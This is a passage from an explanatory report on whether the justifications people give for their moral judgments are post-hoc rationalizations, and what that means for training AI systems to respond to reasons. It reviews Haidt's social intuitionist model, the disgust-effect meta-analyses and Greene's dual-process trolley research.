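# Human moral judgment as after-the-fact justification, and what it means for aligning AI with reasons

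## Alignment by responsiveness to reasons, and what it needs from human justifications

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as they should. Some accounts of alignment hold that these systems should act on good reasons, and an obvious place to learn those reasons is the explanations people offer for their own moral judgments. Moral psychology studies empirically how people come to judge acts right, wrong or permissible, and much of it finds that they do so quickly, without awareness of the steps, and supply the reasons afterwards. A developer who takes the explanations at face value may therefore be teaching an AI system to respect considerations that guided nobody's judgment. How much that matters depends on what the developer needs the explanations for.

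### An agent that responds to reasons

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that "an aligned agent responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it." He means this to cover people, chatbots, coding agents and any future general intelligence, and he thinks it includes nearly every narrower account of alignment. On his view, people who defend rival accounts mostly disagree about which reasons apply to the agent, or about what an appropriate response would be. The definition is so broad that developers can't build anything from it until someone says what the reasons are.

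The aim, which this report calls the reasons-responsive target, is for an AI system to recognize, weigh and act on the reasons that apply to it. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Lazar separates analytical competence, which is knowing which actions the reasons support, from practical competence, which is being disposed to take those actions, and says an agent can have either without the other. His laboratory has so far worked mostly on analytical competence. He admits that this is a bet, since people who want to behave better don't usually start with advanced study of moral philosophy.

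Lazar favors this target because AI agents now work across so many kinds of software and situations that nobody can write a rule for each, and because any list of rules will need interpretation. Having a person review every step would lose most of the benefit of using agents. So some automated system has to pick out the relevant reasons, either inside the agent or in a monitor that watches it.

A separate question is how responsive to reasons an agent must be. Some alignment papers borrow from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, which counts an agent as weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one other scenario, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026), which treats alignment as a kind of social contract, accepts that weak standard for both humans and machines. The standard looks far too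 low for Lazar's purposes, because an agent that would heed a good reason in one possible situation might ignore good reasons in all the others.

### How this differs from satisfying preferences

Most alignment practice aims at preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the system towards whatever the comparisons favour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, examine the model of choice that usually lies behind such methods:

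P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is an option, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choosing it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximization. The developer looks for the utility function U that best fits the choices. The formula has no term for the person's reasons for preferring one option to another.

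Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this omission matters because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. They sketch the process in three stages. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, then trades those evaluations off against each other where possible, and finally decides, which produces the preference. A developer who records only the preference will struggle to predict what the person would endorse when the options are unfamiliar.

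Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object on normative grounds that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences deserve satisfying. The theory gives a system built to satisfy preferences no reason to treat a cruel wish differently from a kind one. A reasons-responsive system would count the cruelty against the act. Their own target differs slightly from Lazar's. They want AI systems to follow normative standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the affected parties have negotiated and agreed on. But negotiation consists largely of people giving each other reasons, so their proposal relies on human justifications at least as heavily as Lazar's does.

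In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) distinguishes simulated value-following from genuine responsiveness to reasons. A lookup table that returns "2" for "1+1" gives the same output as a calculator that does the arithmetic. Spizzirri argues that a system trained to score well on a model of human approval may similarly reproduce the outputs of moral reasoning without doing the reasoning. He also claims that no method that optimizes towards a specified set of values can, by itself, produce genuine responsiveness to reasons. The analogy doesn't establish this stronger claim, because it shows that two mechanisms can share their outputs but leaves open which mechanism a given trained network has.

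### Normative, motivating and stated reasons

The problem with justifications is easier to state if we separate three senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that really counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually led someone to a judgment or action. A stated reason is what someone offers when asked to justify that judgment or action.

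Suppose a woman hoovers her flat at seven in the morning. The flat needs cleaning today and she will have no time later, which is a normative reason to do it now. The noise will also wake a considerate neighbour on one side, which is a normative reason not to. But she does it because she knows the noise will annoy the inconsiderate man on the other side, and this is her motivating reason. When he complains, she tells him that she has no time later. This stated reason is true and does count in favour of hoovering, but it played no part in her doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) supplies the hoovering and both neighbours; the complaint and her reply are added here.

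She could have given him a worse reason by falsely claiming that her landlord insists on early cleaning, which would have been neither normative nor motivating. The encyclopedia also distinguishes merely explanatory reasons, which are facts that explain an action but that the agent didn't act on. A bad night's sleep might explain why the neighbour's manners irritated her that morning, even though she didn't treat it as a reason to hoover.

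The reasons-responsive target concerns normative reasons. What developers can collect in bulk is stated ones.

### What developers want stated reasons for

If the goal is an AI that responds to reasons, the reasons people state might serve as evidence of which considerations count, as training material, and as a standard for checking the system's output.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates well how justifications can serve as evidence. The paper tries to derive written principles for AI behaviour from a dataset in which people choose between two chatbot replies. In one item, the user writes a nonsense sentence about having "a flurk in my glooben". Both replies politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and that its request to rephrase "in English"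 seemed dismissive. The principle to extract is therefore about an open and considerate tone, not length. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that people value detail.

Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn thousands of such comments, together with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into a short list of principles. Survey participants strongly preferred these principles to a list that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone, and rated them as more morally grounded. Models trained on the two lists scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the one trained on the new list put more emphasis on ethics and safety. Bell and colleagues assume that the annotator's comment gives the "actual" reason for the choice, but the data can't show whether the remark about snark produced the choice or came to mind when the annotator had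 to write something down.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues design a system that learns from a moral adviser. The adviser tells the system when an action was impermissible, why, and what it should have done instead.

Work on checking models' moral reasoning has grown quickly. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had philosophers write detailed criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 moral cases, and scored language models' reasoning against those criteria. By Lazar's account, the best models met roughly 60 to 70 per cent of them, weighted by importance. He and a colleague, Menghang Zhu, objected that nobody knew how a human would have scored. They had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done, and agreement with the experts reached as high as 89 per cent. Both tests compare models with what some trained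 people wrote when asked what matters in a case. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also assess more than the final answer, including whether a model connects the right moral reasons to the right features of a case.

### Why verdicts alone do not fix the target

A sceptic about stated reasons might suggest training a system to match people's verdicts without training it on their reasons. Verdicts are judgments that an act is right, wrong or permissible, apart from any reason given, and they are plentiful and easy to collect.

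Ruth and Daniel read about a doctor whose patient asks whether her scan showed anything. The doctor considers saying no to spare her worry. Both readers say he should not lie, Ruth because it would breach the patient's trust and Daniel because the patient will find out. A system trained only on that verdict would satisfy them both.

In a variant of the case, the lie will never come to light, because only the doctor has seen the scan and the patient will die of something unrelated before anyone else looks at it. Ruth's reason still applies, because a lie breaches trust whether or not the patient learns of it. Daniel's no longer does, so unless he has another reason, he should now say that the doctor may lie. The system can't work out which of them to follow from their verdict on the first case, because they agreed on it.

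A developer could separate Ruth from Daniel by collecting more verdicts, including verdicts on undiscoverable lies. But someone would have to suspect that discovery mattered before thinking to ask about it, and that suspicion is already a guess about reasons. Any finite set of verdicts also fits more than one explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about choices. Without further constraints, a utility function that puts all its value on exactly the observed sequence fits a shopper's purchases as well as a sensible one does. Even from a complete record of Daniel's verdicts, a developer would learn only what moves Daniel. His verdicts alone can't settle whether the prospect of discovery is a good reason for honesty, because that is a question about normative reasons.

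Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that reasonable people disagree too much about moral questions for a test of a language model's moral reasoning to rely on one correct answer. They argue that evaluators should assess the quality and consistency of the reasoning. The doctor case shows that judging by verdicts is a problem even where everyone agrees on the answer.

### The challenge in four premises

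So the alignment target needs reasons as well as verdicts, and those reasons need a source. Moral psychology raises a worry about using human justifications as that source.

1. The reasons-responsive target needs a source for what counts as a reason.
2. The available source is what people say in justification of their verdicts.
3. What people say mostly follows verdicts that they reached in another way.
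4. Statements that come about like this are poor evidence.

The conclusion is that developers could build a system that responds to the considerations people naturally cite, but would have no way of telling whether those are the considerations that matter.

The need for a source is hard to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour developing formal theories of reasoning, such as logics of duty and argument, but they grant that people will eventually have to test these theories against human judgments. Lazar's approach, if anything, depends more on a source. He doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He asks instead whether a response is reasonable, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, and someone has to judge whether it meets both conditions.

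Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. Patterns in people's verdicts are also a source, as the doctor case suggests, and so are philosophical theories and settled law, although people defend the theories and the law by stating reasons. We could also use either human reasoning as it is or an idealized version, the reasoning people would do with fuller information and less bias. Premise 3 is an empirical claim. Its best-known support is psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model. In the AI literature, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) already cites Haidt for the view that the reasons people can put into words are mainly after-the-fact justification.

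Premise 4 causes most of the difficulty because it doesn't specify what the statements are "poor evidence" of. It could mean that a stated reason is poor evidence of what moved the speaker (the motive reading) or of what justifies the verdict (the justification reading). In the case of the woman with the hoover, only the first is true. Her neighbour would be wrong to infer from her answer why she hoovered at seven, but right to infer that there was some justification for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note in passing that reasons can justify what people do even if those reasons did not cause it.

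If the psychology is right, it supports the motive reading fairly directly. That is a problem for a developer who wants to predict how Daniel will judge the next case, or who treats an annotator's comment as the true source of a choice. It is less of a problem for a developer who wants to know which considerations count, because the target concerns normative reasons and the conclusion therefore needs the justification reading. Moving from the motive reading to the justification reading takes a further claim, perhaps that people who start from a verdict will find something to say for it whatever the verdict is. If Daniel had begun by approving of the lie, he might have defended it just as fluently by calling it a kindness to the patient. If so, his ability to defend his verdict tells a developer almost nothing about whether it is correct, though the developer can still ask whether the consideration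 he named is a good one.

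## The social intuitionist view: the verdict comes first

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) sets out the social intuitionist model, the main support for premise 3 (that stated reasons mostly come after the verdict). Haidt proposes that a moral judgment is usually an intuition, a verdict that comes to mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of the steps behind it. Reasoning comes later, mainly when somebody asks for a justification. The model is "social" because he thinks people's reasons influence other people's judgments more than their own.

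### The psychology Haidt opposed

When Haidt wrote, moral psychology still largely followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed children and adults about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted people's answers into six stages according to the reasons they gave. Young children judge an act by what happens to the person who does it, so they think punished acts are wrong. Older children appeal to what others approve of, and the most advanced reasoners appeal to principles that don't depend on convention. Kohlberg thought people advance by learning to see a situation from other people's perspectives. He also thought they reach their verdicts by reasoning, though emotions can influence the process. If he was right, the reasons people give in an interview are roughly what produced their verdicts,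 and developers could use those justifications with little worry.

Haidt objected that this research showed only that reasons and verdicts are correlated. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found in 1991, for example, that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. The researchers took the belief to explain the verdict, but a gut feeling against abortion could equally well produce the belief. In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues had asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but they usually condemned the acts anyway. Their reports of how much it would bother them to watch the acts predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. This is also a correlation, so it can't show that the feeling caused the verdict,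 but it makes beliefs about harm a less likely cause.

### The six links

The model has six links, each a process that produces a judgment or acts on one. Haidt expects four of them to account for most moral judgment and the other two to operate occasionally. The doctor who considers lying to his patient about her scan can illustrate all six.

In the *intuitive judgment* link, an event prompts a verdict. When Daniel reads that the doctor might lie, the lie strikes him as wrong before he has thought about it. Haidt regards this as the default for everyday moral judgment.

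*Post-hoc reasoning* is the search for arguments to support a verdict already reached. When someone asks Daniel why the doctor shouldn't lie, he looks for a reason and comes up with the idea that the patient will find out. This search takes effort, so people do it when they need to, typically because someone wants a justification. Haidt thinks most moral reasoning is post-hoc.

In *reasoned persuasion*, a person offers those arguments to someone else. Suppose Daniel's friend Hana thinks the lie would be kind. Daniel tells her that the patient will one day open a letter from the hospital and learn that her doctor deceived her. Hana pictures the woman holding the letter, and the lie now seems wrong to her too. Haidt suspects that moral arguments persuade by triggering new intuitions like Hana's, not by logical force. People offer each other such arguments all the time, but he expects the arguments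 to change few minds when both sides already feel strongly.

*Social persuasion* needs no argument. Hana hears that Daniel and Ruth, whom she likes, both condemn the lie, and this alone shifts her view. Some people in her position would only conform outwardly, but Haidt cites evidence that private judgments often change too. He expects constant pressure towards agreement between friends, and away from it between people who dislike each other.

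In *reasoned judgment*, a person reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. Hana might start from the principle that a lie is wrong only if it harms someone, notice that an undiscoverable lie harms no one, and conclude that the doctor may tell it, though it still feels wrong to her. Haidt expects this to happen rarely, and mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. He suggests the ability may be common only among philosophers.

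*Private reflection* produces a second intuition that competes with the first. Daniel imagines being the patient, living her last months without dread, and begins to feel drawn to the lie. He can then go with the stronger intuition or choose between them by applying a rule. Haidt expects private reflection to occur less often than the four core processes, and mostly when a case gives people conflicting intuitions.

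Four of the six links in Haidt's model involve reasoning, and in three of those (reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection) reasoning can affect the verdict. The model therefore doesn't claim that moral reasoning is a sham, though Haidt doubts that people often change their own minds by reasoning alone. Cordelia Fine has objected that even an instant verdict may depend partly on earlier reasoning. Haidt describes how often the links operate with words like "rare" and "usually" and gives no figures, so the "mostly" in premise 3 is his expectation, not something he measured.

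### Why he doubts that reasoning produces verdicts

Haidt gives four reasons. The first is that intuitive evaluation is quick and widespread. Psychologists had found that people register words, faces and pictures as good or bad within a quarter of a second, and that impressions from five seconds of someone's behaviour closely match those from much longer observation. If people evaluate nearly everything this way, Haidt argues, they probably evaluate conduct this way too. The extrapolation is reasonable, but most of these experiments weren't about moral judgment, and he presents the model as a plausible alternative that still needs testing.

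His second reason is that moral reasoning is usually motivated. People reason more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth. In a 1979 experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their opinions and criticized the ones that didn't. The wish to get on with others also biases people. Those who expected to discuss an issue with someone whose views they knew shifted their stated opinion towards that person's before the conversation began. In an interview with Tamler Sommers, *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), Haidt compared reason to a press secretary, who defends a policy without needing to know why the president adopted it.

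Haidt allows that reasoning may work objectively when people have time, want to be accurate, and have no prior judgment or relationship to protect. He thinks studies of unemotional hypothetical dilemmas may meet these conditions, so he distrusts them as a guide to ordinary life. But an annotator paid to compare two chatbot replies is probably in a situation more like those studies than like a family argument, so by Haidt's account her comments could be less lawyerly than most moral talk.

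Haidt's third reason is that people construct a justification after the verdict and sincerely mistake it for the cause. He draws on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people can't observe the processes behind their own judgments, and on moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a verdict while admitting that they have no reason for it. He suggests that when somebody asks for a reason, people pick one that fits from their culture's norms for praise and blame.

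His most telling moral example comes from research on young children, who often say that an act is wrong because the culprit will get punished. But Turiel showed that they condemn hitting and hair-pulling even when no punishment follows, so they aren't judging by that rule. They are offering a reason that sounds plausible, perhaps one that adults have given them. On this reading, we can learn from Kohlberg's interviews which justifications people of different ages find acceptable, but much less about how they judge.

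The fourth reason is that moral action is more closely linked to emotion than to reasoning. People who score well on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but they also tend to have higher IQs, and Haidt finds the link weak and inconsistent once IQ is accounted for. Two studies found that people of exceptional moral commitment scored no differently from others on Kohlberg's measures of moral reasoning. Psychopaths understand the rules and foresee the harm they cause, but don't care about it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, keep their reasoning ability and their knowledge of moral rules, but they lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions.

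This is the weakest of the four as evidence about verdicts, because someone can judge correctly and then fail to act. Haidt himself says the brain-damaged patients handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally, which suggests that a person can reach a normal verdict without the feeling that usually comes with it.

### How the evidence on emotion has fared

To show that a feeling causes a verdict, an experimenter has to change the feeling while keeping the case the same. Disgust suits this purpose because a bad smell can produce it even when nobody has done anything wrong. In the earliest published experiment of this kind, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short descriptions of moral transgressions, half of which contained the trigger word. They condemned the same behaviour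 more harshly when the description contained the word.

In 2008, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used less subtle methods to induce disgust. They sprayed a commercial "fart spray" near some participants, sat others at a filthy desk, and had others write about a disgusting experience or watch the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. The disgusted participants judged various transgressions more severely than the controls did. For the desk, the writing and the film, however, this held only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

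*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by d = 0.11, where d is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation. An effect this size explains about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgments. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, as one would expect if positive results were easier to publish.

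The smaller published experiments also tended to report larger effects, another common sign of publication bias. Landy and Goodwin corrected for it with a procedure called trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the published record and adds substitutes for them. The published effect fell from 0.17 to −0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. Trim-and-fill is a rough tool, but the unpublished experiments support the same conclusion without any correction. Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 is best read as an upper limit, because someone who has to work at a greasy desk may disapprove of the experimenter, and this disapproval could carry over into the ratings even if the disgust has no effect.

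Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to be an exception, with a small to medium effect. The largest of these effects came from a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, in which 57 people had a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and then judged moral vignettes. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in several laboratories for *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*. Some of their estimates were in the opposite direction to the original effect, and every confidence interval included zero. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure.

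Even where a bodily state affects moral verdicts, the effect may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second experiment, however, those with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences, a difference Landy and Goodwin had not found across the experiments they pooled.

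A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to Haidt. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, report an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, on a scale very close to d. However, 40 of those studies measured how easily people feel disgust in general, and most such research is correlational. The average for temporary, unrelated disgust was 0.30. Dirty surroundings and cleaning tasks had almost no effect. Results varied greatly across studies, and Salvo and colleagues left out unpublished work, where Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. They included the original bitter-drink experiment but not the multi-laboratory replication, although their search ran to October 2021. They found little sign of publication bias, so the question remains open, but the direct replication deserves more weight than an average over such a mixed collection.

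People who are easily disgusted do judge more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) report a correlation of r = 0.23 in data from 72,443 participants. The cause is unclear. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter filth because someone has broken a norm, for instance by not cleaning up after a dog. People who judge harshly may notice such violations more and so feel disgust more often. Conservative politics could also contribute to both disgust and harsh judgment.

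### What depends on the disgust studies

If unrelated disgust has little or no effect, Haidt loses his most direct experimental evidence that feelings cause verdicts. Landy and Goodwin don't conclude that emotion plays no part. Anger at what the doctor did might still cause a verdict about him, and an experiment with a bad smell can't test that. But they cite a study in which participants considered cases where someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted the verdicts better than disgust or sympathy did.

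The claim that the verdict comes first can hold without the disgust studies. Haidt distinguishes intuition from reasoning mainly by its speed and by the person's lack of access to the process, and he insists that intuition is a kind of cognition. Daniel could instantly recognize the lie as a betrayal, with hardly any feeling, and still build his argument afterwards. The findings on motivated reasoning and on the influence of friends don't depend on disgust either.

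But whether a stated reason is accurate depends largely on what the quick process consists of. If Daniel condemned the lie because of a flash of revulsion and then talked about trust, the reason he gave wasn't what led to his verdict. If he condemned it because he quickly recognized a breach of trust, the same words would be accurate, even though he found them only when somebody asked.

In later work, Haidt tried to identify what the quick process responds to. In the interview with Sommers, he listed four foundations of the moral sense: suffering, fairness, hierarchy and purity. His Moral Foundations Theory lists five: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It treats each as an innate mechanism that cultures use to different degrees. Haidt told Sommers that American liberals build their morality on suffering and fairness alone. If he is right, people in a liberal setting have an incentive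 to defend a purity verdict by talking about harm, because their listeners will accept harm as a reason.

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, dispute the mechanism. They found about nine different meanings of "purity" in the research and no good evidence that a separate process underlies purity judgments. They argue that these judgments rest on perceptions of harm, which vary between cultures. When the anthropologist Richard Shweder interviewed Brahmins in India, they condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. They spoke of pollution, but they also believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from the afterlife. Gray and colleagues aren't neutral, because they favour a rival, harm-based theory. If they are right, though, people who cite harm are often giving the real reason for their judgment.

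### What the model implies for premise 3

The model supports premise 3 best when a developer has one person's verdict and their own explanation of it. Even then, the person may have reached the verdict by quickly grasping the consideration they later cite.

The premise fits groups less well than individuals. Daniel mentioned the hospital letter after he had reached his own verdict, but it changed Hana's mind. In a record of how a community argues, stated reasons would therefore be among the causes of people's verdicts, even if Haidt is right about each speaker.

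Haidt cites evidence that making people search for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. Annotators who have to explain their choices might therefore choose differently from those who don't, so developers who want to know how people ordinarily judge would benefit from asking some annotators only for their verdicts.

Haidt presents the model as a description of how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them, and it doesn't imply that their verdicts are wrong. He accepts that intuition has led to disastrous decisions in areas such as public health, but he also calls quick mental operations "generally quite accurate". Concluding that a verdict is false because of how it arose requires a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its support because the process behind it doesn't track the truth.

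Sommers argued to Haidt that evolution selected moral intuitions because they helped people leave offspring, so the model seems to support the view that people are mistaken in believing their moral judgments objectively true. Haidt agreed that no moral facts bind every rational creature, but held that some moral truths, like truths about beauty, depend on the kind of creatures people are, such as the truth that people should care for those under their authority. When asked what made that true, he said he felt like a subject in one of his own dumbfounding experiments. He kept the judgment, and his trouble defending it doesn't show that it was mistaken.

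## The dual-process view: some intuitions deserve less trust

Haidt held that quick moral judgments are mostly accurate but sometimes go disastrously wrong. His model gives a developer little help in telling which are which. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who trained as a philosopher, has tried to distinguish them. His dual-process theory holds that some moral judgments come from automatic emotional responses and others from controlled reasoning about costs and benefits. He argues that the automatic responses deserve trust on the kinds of problems that shaped them, and much less on new ones.

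### The switch and the footbridge

Greene's research began with a puzzle from philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead, and most people say you should. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. His body will stop the trolley, but he will die. Most people say you shouldn't push him, although this too would kill one person to save five.

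An obvious explanation is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, point to a variant that counts against this. The side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them anyway unless the one person's body stops it. Diverting the trolley now uses that person too, yet most people still approve. Greene and his colleagues proposed that people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

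Consequentialism is the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the consequences that matter are everyone's total well-being, with each person counted equally. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome, for instance because they violate somebody's rights. Psychologists in this field call a verdict in favour of saving the greater number "utilitarian" and a verdict against the harm this requires "deontological". They apply these labels whatever the person's reasons, so people who would push the stranger because they dislike strangers give a "utilitarian" answer even if they have never heard of the theory.

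### Scans, distractions and brain damage

In each of the two 2001 experiments, nine undergraduates lay in a brain scanner and responded to 60 dilemmas. Greene and his colleagues classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group, and not merely by redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the stranger is personal by these criteria, but diverting the trolley isn't. During personal dilemmas, areas that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active, and areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it. Greene's team expected this because they thought people had to overcome an emotional response before approving.

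In one dilemma, participants judged whether it was acceptable to smother their own crying baby so that enemy soldiers wouldn't find and kill everyone in hiding, including the baby. Most approved, but slowly. This is evidence against the explanation that people are just slower to give unpopular answers, because approval was the popular answer here.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) points out that these scans compared kinds of dilemma, so they didn't show that the two verdicts came from different processes. Greene's team compared the two verdicts in 2004 and found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with cognitive control, when people approved of a personal harm. But this area is also involved in working memory and in decisions generally, so its activity is weak evidence of any one kind of reasoning. In the same study,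 activity in an area associated with emotion also predicted utilitarian verdicts.

A better test is to interfere with reasoning and see which verdicts are affected. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) had people judge dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen and, in one condition, press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian verdicts but had no significant effect on the speed of deontological ones. Greene's team had thought it might also make utilitarian verdicts less common, but it didn't. So the experiment suggests that controlled reasoning helps people reach utilitarian verdicts, but not that they need much of it.

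The most striking evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues tested six such patients on difficult personal dilemmas, in which a harmful act would bring a clear benefit. The patients gave about five times as many utilitarian verdicts as the comparison group, according to Greene (2009) in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. This was an important exception to Haidt's view that such patients judge hypothetical dilemmas normally. On most other moral dilemmas they do answer much as healthy people do, according to a review of brain-damage studies (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018). Measurements of skin conductance, which reflects emotional arousal, also fit the theory. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes a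 study in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to these dilemmas were less willing to endorse the harm, while the patients endorsed it without showing the response at all.

Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of utilitarian options less often than controls did and showed more emotional arousal. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier result as a general effect of brain injury.

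Still, loss of emotion can't fully explain the effects of ventromedial damage. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, in which case both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like an excess of emotion. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, conclude that a simple account based on altered emotional responses doesn't seem viable. They also note that the game involves real money, while nobody has to act on their judgment about a trolley problem.

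### Utilitarian verdicts are often immediate

In 2009, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues reanalyzed the 2001 response times dilemma by dilemma and found that a few of the dilemmas had produced the whole effect. These proposed a personal harm with no serious benefit to weigh against it, so almost everyone had quickly rejected it. Once the team removed these dilemmas, approving was no slower than disapproving. Greene accepted that the original result was an artifact and called the reanalysis excellent detective work. He argued that the theory could rest on evidence from the digit experiment and the patients instead.

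He also suggested a possible reason why utilitarian verdicts weren't slower overall. In the digit experiment, when there was no second task, people who often gave utilitarian verdicts reached them faster than deontological ones. People who seldom gave utilitarian verdicts took longer to reach them, as he had originally predicted. The second task slowed utilitarian verdicts in both groups.

Later experiments cast more doubt on the idea that reasoning has to overrule a first impulse. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) had 543 people answer dilemmas under time pressure and made 559 others wait before answering. Those in a hurry gave utilitarian verdicts 48.6 per cent of the time, and those who waited 45.3 per cent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what Greene's theory predicts. Giving people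 a second mental task had no significant effect either, in a smaller experiment with 311 participants.

*The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) tested whether individual participants changed their verdicts after deliberating. Participants first answered within a strict deadline while holding a complicated visual pattern in memory, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then answered again with unlimited time. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74 per cent of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 10 per cent were deontological both times, and 11 per cent moved from deontological to utilitarian, which leaves about 5 per cent that moved the other way. So in nearly nine in ten cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer was too. Deliberation rarely changed a verdict, but when it did, it favoured the utilitarian side by about two to one.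 About four in five first answers to these dilemmas were utilitarian, whereas most people refuse to push in the footbridge case, so the figures are less informative about people who approve of pushing.

The number of lives at stake may matter too. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that when killing one person would save five, a demanding memory task made people approve of the killing less often. When it would save 500, the task made no difference. The most natural reading is that people need mental effort to approve only when the benefit isn't obvious, although other researchers dispute that reading.

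Recent work hasn't restored the original picture. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews research on logical, moral and cooperative decisions and finds no solid basis for assuming that one type of answer requires deliberation. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the effect of mental load on sacrificial dilemmas as still debated. Greene has given up the claim that one process is faster. He now thinks that both verdicts come to mind quickly but depend on different brain systems, and his main evidence comes from the patients.

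### What a "utilitarian" verdict measures

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues have questioned whether the two kinds of verdict correspond to the two moral theories. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave the dilemmas from the 2007 patient study, which Koenigs's team had adapted from Greene's, to five professional philosophers. The philosophers judged that fewer than half involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. The original set included a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet, for example, which both theories would normally condemn.

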